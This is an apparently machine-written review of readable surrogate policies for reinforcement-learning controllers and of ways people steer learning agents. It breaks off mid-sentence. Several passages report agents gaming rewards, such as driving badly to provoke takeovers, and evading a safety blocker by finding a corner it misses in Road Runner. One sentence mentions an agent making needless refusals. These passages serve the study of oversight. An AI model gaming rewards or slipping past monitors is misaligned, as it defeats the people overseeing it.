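The forest disagreed with the network much more often than the tree did but earned the same reward, so fidelity did not predict performance here. The tree's disagreements were also mild, since its action was among the network's three highest-ranked actions in 99.9 per cent of states.

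The 78.3 per cent agreement overstates how well the tree describes the network's complicated strategy, because most of it comes from one action. A single leaf covers 89.6 per cent of the samples and always chooses the same rearrangement of one substation. If the test states fall into the leaves in similar proportions, the other 99 leaves together contribute at most 10.4 points of the agreement. A rule that always chose this one action would then match the network in at least 68 per cent of states, which is more than the forest managed. The network used 149 different actions in the recorded states, but a tree with 100 leaves can choose at most 100 of them.

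Dmitruka and Freivalds also compared which inputs the controllers depend on. They shuffled one input at a time across states and measured how much this disturbed each controller. The network depended mainly on line loads, especially the load on line 11, while the tree depended mainly on topology, meaning how the grid's equipment was connected. Someone who read the tree as an account of the network would wrongly conclude that the network acts mainly on topology. Shuffling can mislead when inputs are correlated, so the comparison is not conclusive, but the difference appears for both single inputs and groups of inputs.

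The tree can predict the network without using what the network uses, possibly because the wiring partly results from the controller's own earlier switching. The wiring would then reflect what the network did last, which gives some indication of what it will do next. A rule that relies on this could fail when the same wiring occurs with unusual loads, and Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that the tree may generalise poorly in such cases.

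The tree also behaves in some risky ways that its higher reward does not reflect. In one episode it lasted the full three weeks but briefly loaded a line to more than 120 per cent of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so the episode still counts as a success. Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect that the tree does not distinguish finely enough between similar states. They recommend hard limits on its actions and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar situations before anyone uses it on a real grid.

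The paper gives three reasons why the student tree may have outperformed the network. First, the network's training was incomplete, so it still spread its probability over several actions and sometimes took a poor one, whereas the tree always gives the same answer in the same state. Second, the tree learned only from stressed states, so it used its few leaves for decisions that matter. Third, the wiring may be a better basis for switching than the loads. The comparison doesn't include a run in which the network always took its most probable action, which would have tested the explanation about randomness. If randomness was the main problem, the engineer could have fixed it without a tree. The totals for the tree and the forest, 472,802 and 472,804 steps, hint at this explanation, since both may have been repeating the network's most probable action.

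Given these results, an engineer could reasonably replace the network with the tree after adding safeguards, but it would be a mistake to keep using the network and give operators the tree as an explanation of it.

### A vocabulary that operators recognise

DeRAN, the system for mobile networks in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tries to give its surrogates a better vocabulary. Its two tasks are dividing radio blocks among the three services and deciding whether a phone should stay with its current cell or switch to a neighbouring one.

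Experts first choose a few concepts and list the measurements that each may use. For the division of blocks, the concepts are the demand for high-speed data, the stress on the low-delay service, the load on the three services and the quality of the radio channel. A small neural network for each concept turns its measurements into a number between 0 and 1. Training uses no correct values for the concepts and adjusts the networks until a weighted sum of their numbers comes as close as possible to the teacher's outputs.

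DeRAN next searches for a formula for each service. One result, for the low-delay service, is

score = 1.74 × stress + 1.26 × stress² + 0.62 × stress × load − 0.74 × channel quality

With a load of 0.5 and a channel quality of 0.6, increasing stress from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the score from 0.02 to 2.00. An engineer can see that the service's claim on the blocks grows faster as stress increases.

For handovers, DeRAN learns weighted if-then rules and keeps the strongest. The phone switches cells in any of three situations:

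- the new cell's signal is better by more than 0.12 and its load is below 0.47;
- the present signal is below 0.32 and the new one is above 0.58;
- the measure of poor service is above 0.50, the new signal is above 0.63 and the new cell's load is below 0.42.

Otherwise it stays where it is. These rules resemble the handover conditions in mobile-network standards, so network engineers can check them against conditions they already know.

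A shield then checks each action. Fixed rules correct obvious violations, such as shares that add up to more than the available blocks. Another small neural network estimates the risk that the action will lead to poor service. If the risk is too high, the software discards the action and repeats one that worked in the most similar earlier situation.

The researchers tested DeRAN on a live indoor 5G network with 14 smartphones, in five runs of 10,000 decisions, one every half second. It earned 78 per cent of the teacher's reward for dividing blocks and 87 per cent for handovers. However, users missed their target bitrate only 3.6 per cent of the time under DeRAN, compared with 7.4 per cent under the teacher. The reward falls when users miss their targets and rises when the controller uses fewer blocks, so DeRAN probably lost reward by using more blocks than the teacher did.

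The researchers compared readability by counting the symbols in each surrogate. For dividing blocks, DeRAN's formulas contained 56 symbols and earned an average reward of 0.71 per step. The graph of Duttagupta and colleagues used 206 symbols and earned 0.65, and a decision tree fitted to the raw measurements used 532 and earned 0.43. For handovers, DeRAN used 26 symbols and earned 0.71, the graph used 152 and earned 0.55, and the tree used 103 and earned 0.38. This comparison favors DeRAN because the count excludes the neural networks that compute its concepts, and the decision tree needs no such networks. The graph was also originally a record of what an agent did, not a substitute for the agent.

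More useful evidence comes from the tests in which the researchers removed or replaced one part at a time.

| Version | Blocks: reward (% of teacher's) | Blocks: bitrate targets missed (%) | Handovers: reward (% of teacher's) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100 | 7.4 | 100 |
| DeRAN, complete | 78.2 | 3.6 | 87.1 |
| Neural network in place of the formulas or rules | 86.8 | 2.9 | 86.8 |
| Weighted sum in place of the formulas or rules | 74.3 | 11.2 | 79.4 |
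| Raw measurements in place of the concepts | 58.3 | 15.2 | 54.3 |
| No shield | 62.2 | 17.6 | 80.5 |

These figures show roughly how much a limited vocabulary reduces performance. In dividing blocks, a neural network working from the four concepts earned 13 per cent less than the teacher. The network could combine the concepts in any way, so most of that loss probably came from what the concepts leave out, though some may come from imperfect copying. The formulas lost another 9 percentage points. For handovers, using the concepts again lowered performance by about 13 per cent, and the readable rules lowered it no further.

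The surrogates did far worse when given the raw measurements instead of the concepts. With a dozen or more inputs, the search for a formula ran out of time before it found a good one. The concepts discard information that the teacher uses, but they keep the search manageable, and adding more of them would make it harder.

The formulas also depend heavily on the shield. Without it, they earned 62 per cent of the teacher's reward and missed more than twice as many bitrate targets as the teacher, so the headline figure of 78 per cent reflects the formulas and the shield together. Whenever the shield substitutes an earlier action, the formula does not explain why the network acted as it did, and the decision to intervene comes from a neural network that people cannot interpret.

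The concepts may not be quite what their names suggest. The researchers checked how each measurement affects its concept and found that stress on the low-delay service rises as channel quality falls, which makes sense. But they describe the other measurement behind this concept as a delay in one place and an error rate in another, so an operator who reads "stress" in the formula wouldn't know which of the two it includes.

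### Does readability have to cost reward?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on the same data. Readable results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. Rudin makes this claim mainly for data with meaningful inputs, and for prediction rather than control. A robot controller has to get many fast, precise decisions right in a row.

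Ringer and Tokic copied networks for ten standard control tasks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves. On most tasks the tree scored about as well as the network. On a running robot, the tree scored 5,023, 44 per cent below the network's 8,898, and on a walking robot it got less than half the network's score. In a moon-landing task the tree did better, scoring 233 against 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network had fitted its training too closely and that a simpler policy generalised better. The network was also weak, since the task counts as solved at 200. The power-grid teacher had not finished training either, so a poor teacher may explain much of the tree's advantage in both cases.

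The loss on the running robot depends partly on the size of the tree. Bastani and colleagues fitted a tree of 9,757 nodes to such a robot, and it earned only 4 per cent less than the network it approximated. That network, however, was much weaker than the one Ringer and Tokic used. A tree with 1,024 leaves has only 2,047 nodes, which is still far too many to read from start to finish.

Smaller trees do not always perform worse. Ringer and Tokic cut a tree down step by step in a version of the moon-landing task with continuously adjustable engines. It scored 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 and 206 with 32. Scores varied so much between episodes that some of these differences could be noise. But the 32-leaf tree still landed well enough to count as solving the task, so most of the original leaves were unnecessary for that. A comparison of only the 1,024-leaf and 116-leaf trees would have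 shown a trade-off between size and performance that was partly due to not finding the best small tree.

Kohler and colleagues tested the relation between readability and reward more broadly, again measuring readability by running time and file size. They first translated every policy into plain code that runs one operation after another. Without this step, large and small trees got similar readability scores, which contradicts studies of human readers.

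The results differed by task. In moon landing, policies could become more readable up to a point without losing reward, and a small neural network gave the best balance between readability and reward. In the video game Pong, a tree gave the best balance, and the least readable students could not solve the game. Pong does not require a simple policy, though, since the teacher that solved it was a neural network. In Seaquest, a submarine game that Kohler and colleagues describe to the policy with 180 numbers, no student of any kind reached the target score. Across all the tasks, the number of inputs best predicted how readable a good policy could be.

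Neither running time nor file size depends on what the inputs mean. If an engineer renamed "low-delay queue" to "Feature 4", the kind of label participants saw in the *ReShap* (2026) user study, the policy would run just as fast and its file would be about the same size. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that counting leaves has a similar weakness, because people may find a larger tree easier to read if its inputs are clear. These measures can show that a policy is short, but an engineer has to ask operators whether they understand it.

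### If the surrogate works, why keep the network?

Rudin also argues that if a surrogate were completely faithful to the original model, it would be equivalent to that model, and nobody would need the original. Any less faithful surrogate is sometimes wrong. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time gives a wrong explanation in a tenth of cases, and a user who doesn't know which cases those are has no good reason to trust any of the explanations. Rudin concludes that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models that are readable from the start.

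A perfect surrogate would make the original network unnecessary, but an engineer can also discard the network if an imperfect surrogate performs better. The power-grid tree matched its teacher network's top action in only 78.3 per cent of states and seems to have chosen actions on a different basis, yet it ran the simulated grid better than the teacher did.

The argument about imperfect surrogates is weaker for controllers, because a user who runs the tree beside the network as a monitor can see when the tree has predicted the wrong action. But this check cannot reveal whether the tree and the network agree for different reasons, and Rudin has a stronger example of that problem. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The simple model used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it.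 Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history. Checking more predictions would not have settled whether it does.

Dmitruka and Freivalds found the mismatch in the power-grid study by shuffling the network's own inputs. An imperfect surrogate need not mislead anyone if engineers run such tests and report the results with it. Rudin would also call surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which would be more accurate for the power-grid tree.

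Defenders of surrogates also reply that engineers still need the network as a teacher. Neural networks learn well by trial and error, whereas trees learn poorly because a small change near the top can alter the decision in a large share of states. Rudin partly agrees, accepting that unreadable models can help researchers find out what performance is possible, as long as they are not the final product. The reply therefore justifies training a network first but not leaving it in control.

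It is also not true of every task. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) trains trees by reinforcement learning with no teacher to copy. Its method, SYMPOL, uses ordinary yes-or-no splits when the tree acts, but treats them as smooth when calculating how to improve them. A neural network still estimates the value of each state during training, but never chooses an action.

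| Task | Tree trained directly | Tree copied from a network | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Moon landing | −57 | −150 | 241 |
| Crossing a grid with lava | 0.953 | 0.799 | 0.760 |

(The copied trees are the larger of two sizes that the researchers tried, with about 290 nodes on average. The directly trained trees had about 50.)

In the lava task, the directly trained tree beat both the network and the tree copied from it. In moon landing, both trees failed badly and the network succeeded. Ringer and Tokic's 32-leaf tree, made by copying a network into a large tree and cutting that down, suggests that small trees can land well, at least in the version with adjustable engines. This is weak evidence because the two studies trained their policies differently, but it supports the idea that a good small tree may exist and still be hard to find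 without a network to copy.

Training a tree directly also makes its faults easier to trace, because the tree is the policy itself and not a copy. Marton and colleagues trained a tree on a grid task where the goal was always in the same corner. The tree solved the task, but when they read it, they saw that it had learned to follow a wall and avoid lava, not to look for the goal. It got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. They retrained it with random positions, and the new tree coped. If they had found the same fault in a tree copied from a network, they would not have known whether the network shared the fault or the copying had introduced it. Copying did introduce a fault in the Pong tree that Bastani and colleagues repaired.

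Engineers have the most reason to keep a network in control when no readable policy performs nearly as well, as with the running robot or Seaquest. But surrogates copy the network least accurately on those tasks. Where a surrogate performs as well as the network, engineers can put it in control and no longer need it to explain the network. A surrogate used only as an explanation is therefore often one that performed too poorly to be the controller, and Rudin's warning applies fully to it.

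## How people steer a learning agent

An explanation or a surrogate can show an operator that a controller keeps giving the low-delay service too few blocks, but the operator needs human-in-the-loop steering to correct this. Steering methods differ in what the person supplies and when, as these examples for the three-service controller show.

| What the person supplies | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
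| Ratings of single actions | During training, seconds after the action | Press "bad" when the low-delay service gets too few blocks |
| Preferences | During training, at the person's own pace | Choose the better of two recordings |
| Demonstrations | Usually before training | Divide the blocks by hand in a slowed-down simulation |
| Takeovers | During training, while the agent acts | Seize control when a queue starts to grow |
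| Constraints | Before the agent acts | "Never fewer than 3 blocks" |
| Edits to a readable policy | After training | Change an 11 in one rule to a 13 |

An operator steers an agent only if something they do can change its actions or its training. A dashboard that allows neither is at most an explanation. Silence is a borderline case. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, which learns from a trainer's ratings and ignores silence, because a trainer who presses nothing may have stopped paying attention. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the absence of a takeover as a sign that the agent behaved acceptably, so whatever the agent does while its supervisor looks away also counts as acceptable.

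### Ratings of single actions

TAMER learns a function Ĥ(*s*, *a*) that predicts how the trainer would rate action *a* in state *s*, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The agent receives no other reward and does not add up future ratings, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the consequences. A trainer who understands queues can press "good" as soon as the agent makes the three-block move, while an ordinary agent has to discover the move's later gains by trial and error.

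People take time to react, and by then the agent may have acted again. In Knox and Stone's version of mountain car, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. They assumed that a trainer's delay was equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, and gave each recent step a credit equal to the probability that the rating referred to it. If a rating arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because it began less than 0.2 seconds earlier. The step before it covers 0.1 seconds of the 0.4-second range of possible delays, so it gets 0.25. The two steps before that get 0.375 each. TAMER then adjusts its prediction for this weighted mixture of steps towards the actual rating.

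Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines per game. Two methods without human trainers had learned nothing by then, but after 3,000 to 5,000 games they cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. With human ratings, the agent thus learned faster at first but reached a much lower level of play. Most trainers stopped by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further.

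*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's linear model with a neural network so that the agent could learn from a video-game screen. In the game used, Atari Bowling, trainers tended to wait and see how many pins fell before giving a rating. *Deep TAMER* therefore spread each rating over everything that had happened between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. At 20 frames a second, that is about 76 frames, most of them irrelevant to the throw. A trainer gave around 1,000 ratings in a session, which presumably let the irrelevant frames average out. A narrower window, closer to ordinary reaction times, gave worse results.

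After 15 minutes of training, six of the nine trainers had agents that bowled better than they did. The 15 minutes exclude the trainer's practice session and the time spent preparing the part of the network that compresses the screen. These six trainers supplied judgement rather than skill, since they could recognise a good throw without being able to make one.

### Preferences between clips

Ratings require someone to watch the agent as it acts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) removed this requirement by showing people pairs of recorded clips, each one to two seconds long. The person picks the better clip, calls the two equal or declines to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learns a reward r̂(*s*, *a*) that fits people's choices, and the agent trains on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparisons,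 reward learning and agent training all run at the same time, so people keep judging the agent's latest behaviour.

The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips, then

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

If the model predicts a total reward of 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, the probability that the person prefers clip 1 is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2, so picking clip 2 changes the model's rewards more. Only the difference R₁ − R₂ matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would give the same probabilities. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. Christiano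 and colleagues also assumed that people choose at random 10 per cent of the time, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps one careless answer from distorting the model.

On simulated robots, 700 human comparisons let the agent nearly match one trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents made progress on most of the games, but in Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The comparisons came from contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task and did not know the algorithm.

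The formula is still widely used. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) calls this approach the standard framework for learning from preferences, and *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies it to self-driving cars by asking people which of two drives was more ethically appropriate.

### Taking over the controls

In takeover learning, a person supervises the agent and seizes the controls when it is about to make a mistake. This yields two pieces of information at once, a good action from the person and a bad one that the agent was about to take. The method of Peng and colleagues trains the action-value function Q towards +1 for the human action and −1 for the action it replaced. It then spreads these values to the states in which nobody intervened, using the ordinary rule of reinforcement learning with the reward left out:

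Q(*s*, *a*) ≈ γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*)

If the person's action is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, the step before it is worth 0.9 and the step before that 0.81. Without spreading value back to earlier steps in this way, the trained agent completed only 22 per cent of simulated drives, down from 86 per cent.

A simpler design gives the agent a reward of 1 whenever the human drives. An agent trained this way learned to drive badly all the time, because bad driving made the person take over and so earned the reward.

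Their simulation had heavy traffic, and the agent trained for 40,000 steps, with a person in control for 37 per cent of them. It then reached its destination on its own in 86 per cent of test drives. The best agent that learned by trial and error managed 82 per cent after a million steps. Simply imitating 30,000 steps of recorded human driving produced an agent that succeeded 7 per cent of the time, even though the human driver succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The takeovers used half as much human driving but concentrated it on situations that the agent had got itself into, which is also why DAgger does better than plain imitation. (These figures come from the best version of each agent saved during training, which flatters all the methods.)

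Peng and colleagues also stress safety during training. Their agent crashed about 77 times, while the safest trial-and-error learner crashed 1,740 times. But the two agents' crash rates were similar, at 1.9 and 1.7 per thousand steps respectively. The human supervisor reduced the total number of crashes by cutting training to one twenty-fifth of the length.

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) used a later version of the method to train a physical four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch, with no reward, in at most 15 minutes each. One task was to drive forward without hitting anything, including people who might suddenly step in the way. The other was to follow a person at a distance and stop when the person stopped. Both are hard to learn in simulation because nobody can simulate camera noise and human movement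 accurately, but people can easily demonstrate them. Takeover learning requires a person who can demonstrate the task, so it wouldn't work for a robot that no person can operate.

### Robots that learn to assemble things

The strongest evidence that human input pays comes from HIL-SERL, a system for robot arms that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tested on real tasks such as assembling a computer motherboard. Unlike the two takeover methods above, it uses a reward. Training has three stages:

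1. An operator moves the robot by remote control to collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. These train a classifier that will later give the robot a reward only when it completes the task.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times.
3. The robot practises by reinforcement learning. The operator watches and, when the robot gets stuck or into trouble, takes over briefly with a hand-held controller.

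The software stores the operator's corrections with the demonstrations, and half of every training batch comes from that store. The corrections therefore keep influencing the robot even when they are a tiny share of its experience.

For most tasks, the researchers compared a robot trained with HIL-SERL to one that had the same number of practice runs and a similar number of corrections but learned only to imitate the operator. Each success rate in this selection comes from 100 trials.

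| Task | HIL-SERL training time (hours) | Success with imitation (%) | Success with HIL-SERL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95 | 100 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 | 79 | 100 |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 | 41 | 100 |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29 | 100 |
| Fitting a timing belt on pulleys | 6 | 2 | 100 |

Over 12 tasks, the average success rate was 49.7 per cent with imitation and 100 per cent with HIL-SERL, although a hundred successes in a row are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. The HIL-SERL robots were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for imitation. This is because discounting makes a reward worth more the sooner it comes, while imitation does not reward a robot for being faster than the operator.

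This comparison shows that reinforcement learning makes better use of corrections than imitation does, but not that corrections are necessary, since both robots had them. To test this, Luo and colleagues trained robots on three tasks with no corrections and 200 demonstrations, about ten times the usual number. The success rate fell to 48 per cent for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard. It stayed at 100 per cent for flipping an object in a pan, but the full system had not used live corrections for that task either. The direct evidence for corrections therefore comes from two tasks, but removing them had a very large effect on both, which a shortage of demonstrations cannot explain. With no human input at all, the robots failed at all three tasks every time.

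Luo and colleagues also measured the share of time steps in which the operator was in control. The operator made long corrections early in training and shorter ones later, and by the end the share had fallen to zero in the tasks they plotted. With imitation, the share did not fall consistently. The finished robot works without a supervisor, so the operator's reaction time limits only the training, but there it restricts what people can correct. In one task the robot knocks a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, which is too fast for anyone to intervene, so the researchers supplied 30 demonstrations instead.

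Later work has tried to get more from each correction. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) uses corrections to adjust the reward as well as the policy, and reports 28 per cent less human effort than strong competing methods on six tasks. According to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), researchers now also use human corrections to fine-tune large models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The paper criticises these methods for making the robot learn the entire task, including the easy parts, by reinforcement learning, and for not explicitly preparing it for changes in what its cameras see.

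### Constraints and direct edits

A person can also steer an agent without watching it, by writing a rule in advance and having a shield replace any action that would break the rule. To enforce a minimum number of blocks, the shield only has to compare two numbers. Other rules require it to look ahead. If a delivery robot needs three steps to stop, a shield that waits until the robot is one step from a wall can't prevent a collision. The shield has to intervene while a safe sequence of actions still exists.

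*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build such shields automatically. An engineer states the rule in temporal logic, a notation for claims about sequences of events, and supplies a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm then works out which actions to block. The shield does not depend on the network's internals, so it works equally well on a policy that nobody understands. In the paper's experiments, agents with a shield performed at least as well as those without, and most of them learned better. The main drawback is that someone has to know, at least roughly, when each action is unsafe, and if the model is wrong, the shield can let a dangerous action through.

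A shield overrides the policy without fixing its faults. Editing the policy directly does fix them, as when Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree. A person can make such an edit only if the policy is readable, because no single weight in a neural network corresponds to "give 11 blocks". The logical rules that operators write for the system of Duttagupta and colleagues are readable, but like a shield, they leave the agent's network unchanged.

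### Changing the goal

Post-hoc explanations and surrogates take the policy's goal as given, and a perfect copy of a controller with a bad reward is another bad controller. Steering can replace the goal. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Nobody had to define a backflip in terms of joint angles and speeds, and nobody could have demonstrated one with that body. (The researchers made these comparisons themselves, so the result is weaker evidence about untrained users than their results with contractors.)

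People can also add knowledge that the existing reward lacks. For a simulated four-legged robot, the contractors were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The robot then learned to move better than one trained on artificial choices based on the true reward. That reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the contractors' preferences were more useful. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent rarely overtakes another car by chance, so it rarely discovers that overtaking earns points. People tended to prefer clips in which the car made any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent useful feedback much earlier.

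An operator could have moved Asdikian and colleagues' overcautious admission agent towards a better balance by preferring recordings with fewer needless refusals, without finding the cause or working out a better reward.

Some forms of steering affect only how an agent reaches its goal. In HIL-SERL, the classifier defines success and the person's corrections help the robot reach it, while a shield forbids some ways of reaching a goal. But with TAMER, preference learning and the reward-free takeover methods, the person's input is the only source of the goal, so the goal lacks whatever that input leaves out. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies.

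### Whether steering explains anything

Explanations carry information from the agent to the person, and steering carries it the other way. Guo and colleagues list both as ways to make a controller transparent, but a person can correct an agent without understanding it. Knox and Stone told their trainers nothing about how the agent learned or what information it used. In mountain car, the four trainers with no background in computer science did at least as well as the fifteen who had one. Knox and Stone see it as an advantage that trainers don't need this knowledge, because a trainer may know that the agent did badly without knowing exactly why.

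Steering leaves behind information that may help explain the agent's behaviour. TAMER's predicted ratings determine every action, so they describe the policy perfectly. But in Deep TAMER these ratings come from a neural network, which is as hard to read as any other neural network policy. A log of takeovers is easier to read and shows where the supervisor distrusted the agent. An engineer can use it to decide where to look for a fault, but it does not explain the fault.

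In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) treat steering and explanation as separate but argue that explainability is critical at every stage of human involvement, from designing and training the agent to evaluating and deploying it. During training, an explanation would show the human expert the current policy and the effect of their guidance. HIL-SERL is a counterexample for this stage, since its operators saw only what the robot did and still trained it to succeed in every trial. The case for explainability is more convincing for evaluation, when someone has to decide whether the agent will cope with untested situations.

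What a person needs in order to steer a learning agent depends on whether they are correcting its outcomes or its reasons. To correct an outcome, they must see that something went wrong, know a better action or at least a better result, and be able to respond while the agent is still learning. For example, an operator who sees a memory card tilt in the gripper during training can straighten it without knowing which pixels caused the network's error.

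When an agent does the right thing for the wrong reason, a person watching its actions sees nothing to correct. For example, the goal was always in the same corner for the wall-following tree of Marton and colleagues, so a trainer would have pressed "good" at nearly every step and reinforced the mistake. The researchers found the mistake by reading the tree. Moving the goal would also have revealed it, but they would first have needed some reason to try that.

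An agent can also learn the wrong rule from a correction that is right. Suppose an operator gives the low-delay service 11 blocks when its queue is long and it is sending many packets. The agent may learn to respond to the queue or to the number of packets. Ten more corrections under the same traffic would not separate the two, but a single correction made when the queue is long and few packets are being sent would. If an explanation shows that the agent relies on packets, the operator knows to look for such a moment, whereas someone who sees only the agent's actions could find one only by luck.

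## Delay, scarcity and inconsistency in human feedback

Guo and colleagues complain that human feedback is slow, which can mean two things. A response may come too late to affect the decision it concerns, or people may have time to review only a small share of decisions. Their other main complaint, inconsistency, is a separate problem, because reviewers can contradict each other or their own earlier judgements even when they aren't rushed.

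Human feedback on the three-service controller would be both scarce and late. In its live test, DeRAN made a decision every half second, or 172,800 a day. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each decision could check 8,640 a day (5 per cent) working around the clock, or 2,880 (1.7 per cent) in an eight-hour shift. A reply after two seconds would concern a decision four steps old. For a controller that acts every 250 milliseconds, the round-the-clock reviewer could check 2.5 per cent of decisions, and the two-second reply would be eight steps late.

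More staff would solve only the scarcity of feedback. Twenty reviewers working at once could check every decision, which would take 60 people in eight-hour shifts to cover a full day. Each verdict would still arrive ten seconds late, after the agent had made another 20 decisions.

Whether reviewing 5 per cent of decisions is enough depends on what the reviews are for. If 1 per cent of decisions are bad, a random sample of 8,640 lets an operator estimate that rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. But if the controller makes 20 dangerous decisions a day, the reviewers will see an average of one a day, and none on about 36 per cent of days.

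### How quickly a network needs an answer

O-RAN is a set of specifications for building mobile networks from interchangeable parts. The *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026), published by the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, distinguishes three kinds of control loop by speed. The three-service controller belongs to the near-real-time kind.

The best measurements of how fast people can step in come from research on automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. After a warning or a critical event, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to brake, steer or press a button.

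| Control loop | Time for one cycle | Typical decisions | Cycles in 2.72 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the radio equipment | Under 10 ms | Scheduling of transmissions | More than 272 |
| Near-real-time | 10 ms to 1 s | Blocks for each service, handovers | About 3 to 272 |
| Non-real-time | 1 s or more | Policies for the faster controllers, energy saving | At most about 3 |

Response times vary widely around the average. Drivers took 2.25 seconds to take over in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in non-urgent ones. The longest average, 19.79 seconds, comes from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. Holding a phone or similar device added 1.33 seconds, and drivers were one second faster the second time they took over. In a handful of studies, drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to a warning by sound or vibration than to a purely visual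 one. Better alarms can therefore shorten the delay considerably.

People who are already paying attention may be faster still. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a later review, calculates an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. The drivers were presumably test drivers with their eyes on the road. But an alarm can come too late even for attentive drivers. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars in situations where the cars left their lanes. One warned the driver 0.56 seconds beforehand and the other 0.47 seconds, which is less time than even the fastest average that Zhang and colleagues found, 0.69 seconds.

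These figures measure when a driver acts, not whether the action is right. A network operator would probably need longer, because they have to compare several measurements before choosing an allocation.

The standard still gives people time to intervene, because the non-real-time loop, which among other tasks sends policies to the near-real-time controller, has a minimum cycle time but no maximum. ETSI notes that a stable system needs the slower loop to be much slower than the faster one it guides. An operator who makes one policy change a day, such as raising the minimum for the low-delay service from 3 blocks to 5, is therefore working at a suitable speed. Fiandrino and colleagues also list settings, such as antenna direction and coverage radius, that networks change only every few seconds, hours or even days. A person could approve many of those changes one by one.

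### Keeping an agent from making a single serious mistake

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) measured how much human time it takes to protect an agent from catastrophes while it learns. They used three Atari games and defined a catastrophe in each. The agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen in Pong, avoid shooting its own defences in Space Invaders, and avoid losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

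For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of the slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty each time. The researchers then trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The blocker supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. Because a missed catastrophe is worse than a needless intervention, the researchers set the blocker to intervene even when its confidence was fairly low.

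Without supervision, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the blocker supervised them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes. An agent that received penalties but had no blocker kept returning to the forbidden zone, apparently because it forgot how bad the zone was after avoiding it for a while. The blocker therefore has to stay on permanently.

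Road Runner was harder because an agent can earn extra points there by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. The first blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker failed to detect the danger. The death rate then rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

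Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames used to train the blocker and found mistakes in the human labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The rate without supervision was 0.005. The original labelling had taken hours, so 20 minutes of careful checking probably helped far more than another 20 minutes of supervision would have.

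The conditions favoured the human supervisors. Two of the researchers acted as the supervisors, and they chose catastrophes that a person could recognise and prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would not have met this criterion, because the decisive error often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

To estimate the labour for other tasks, the paper uses a simple formula:

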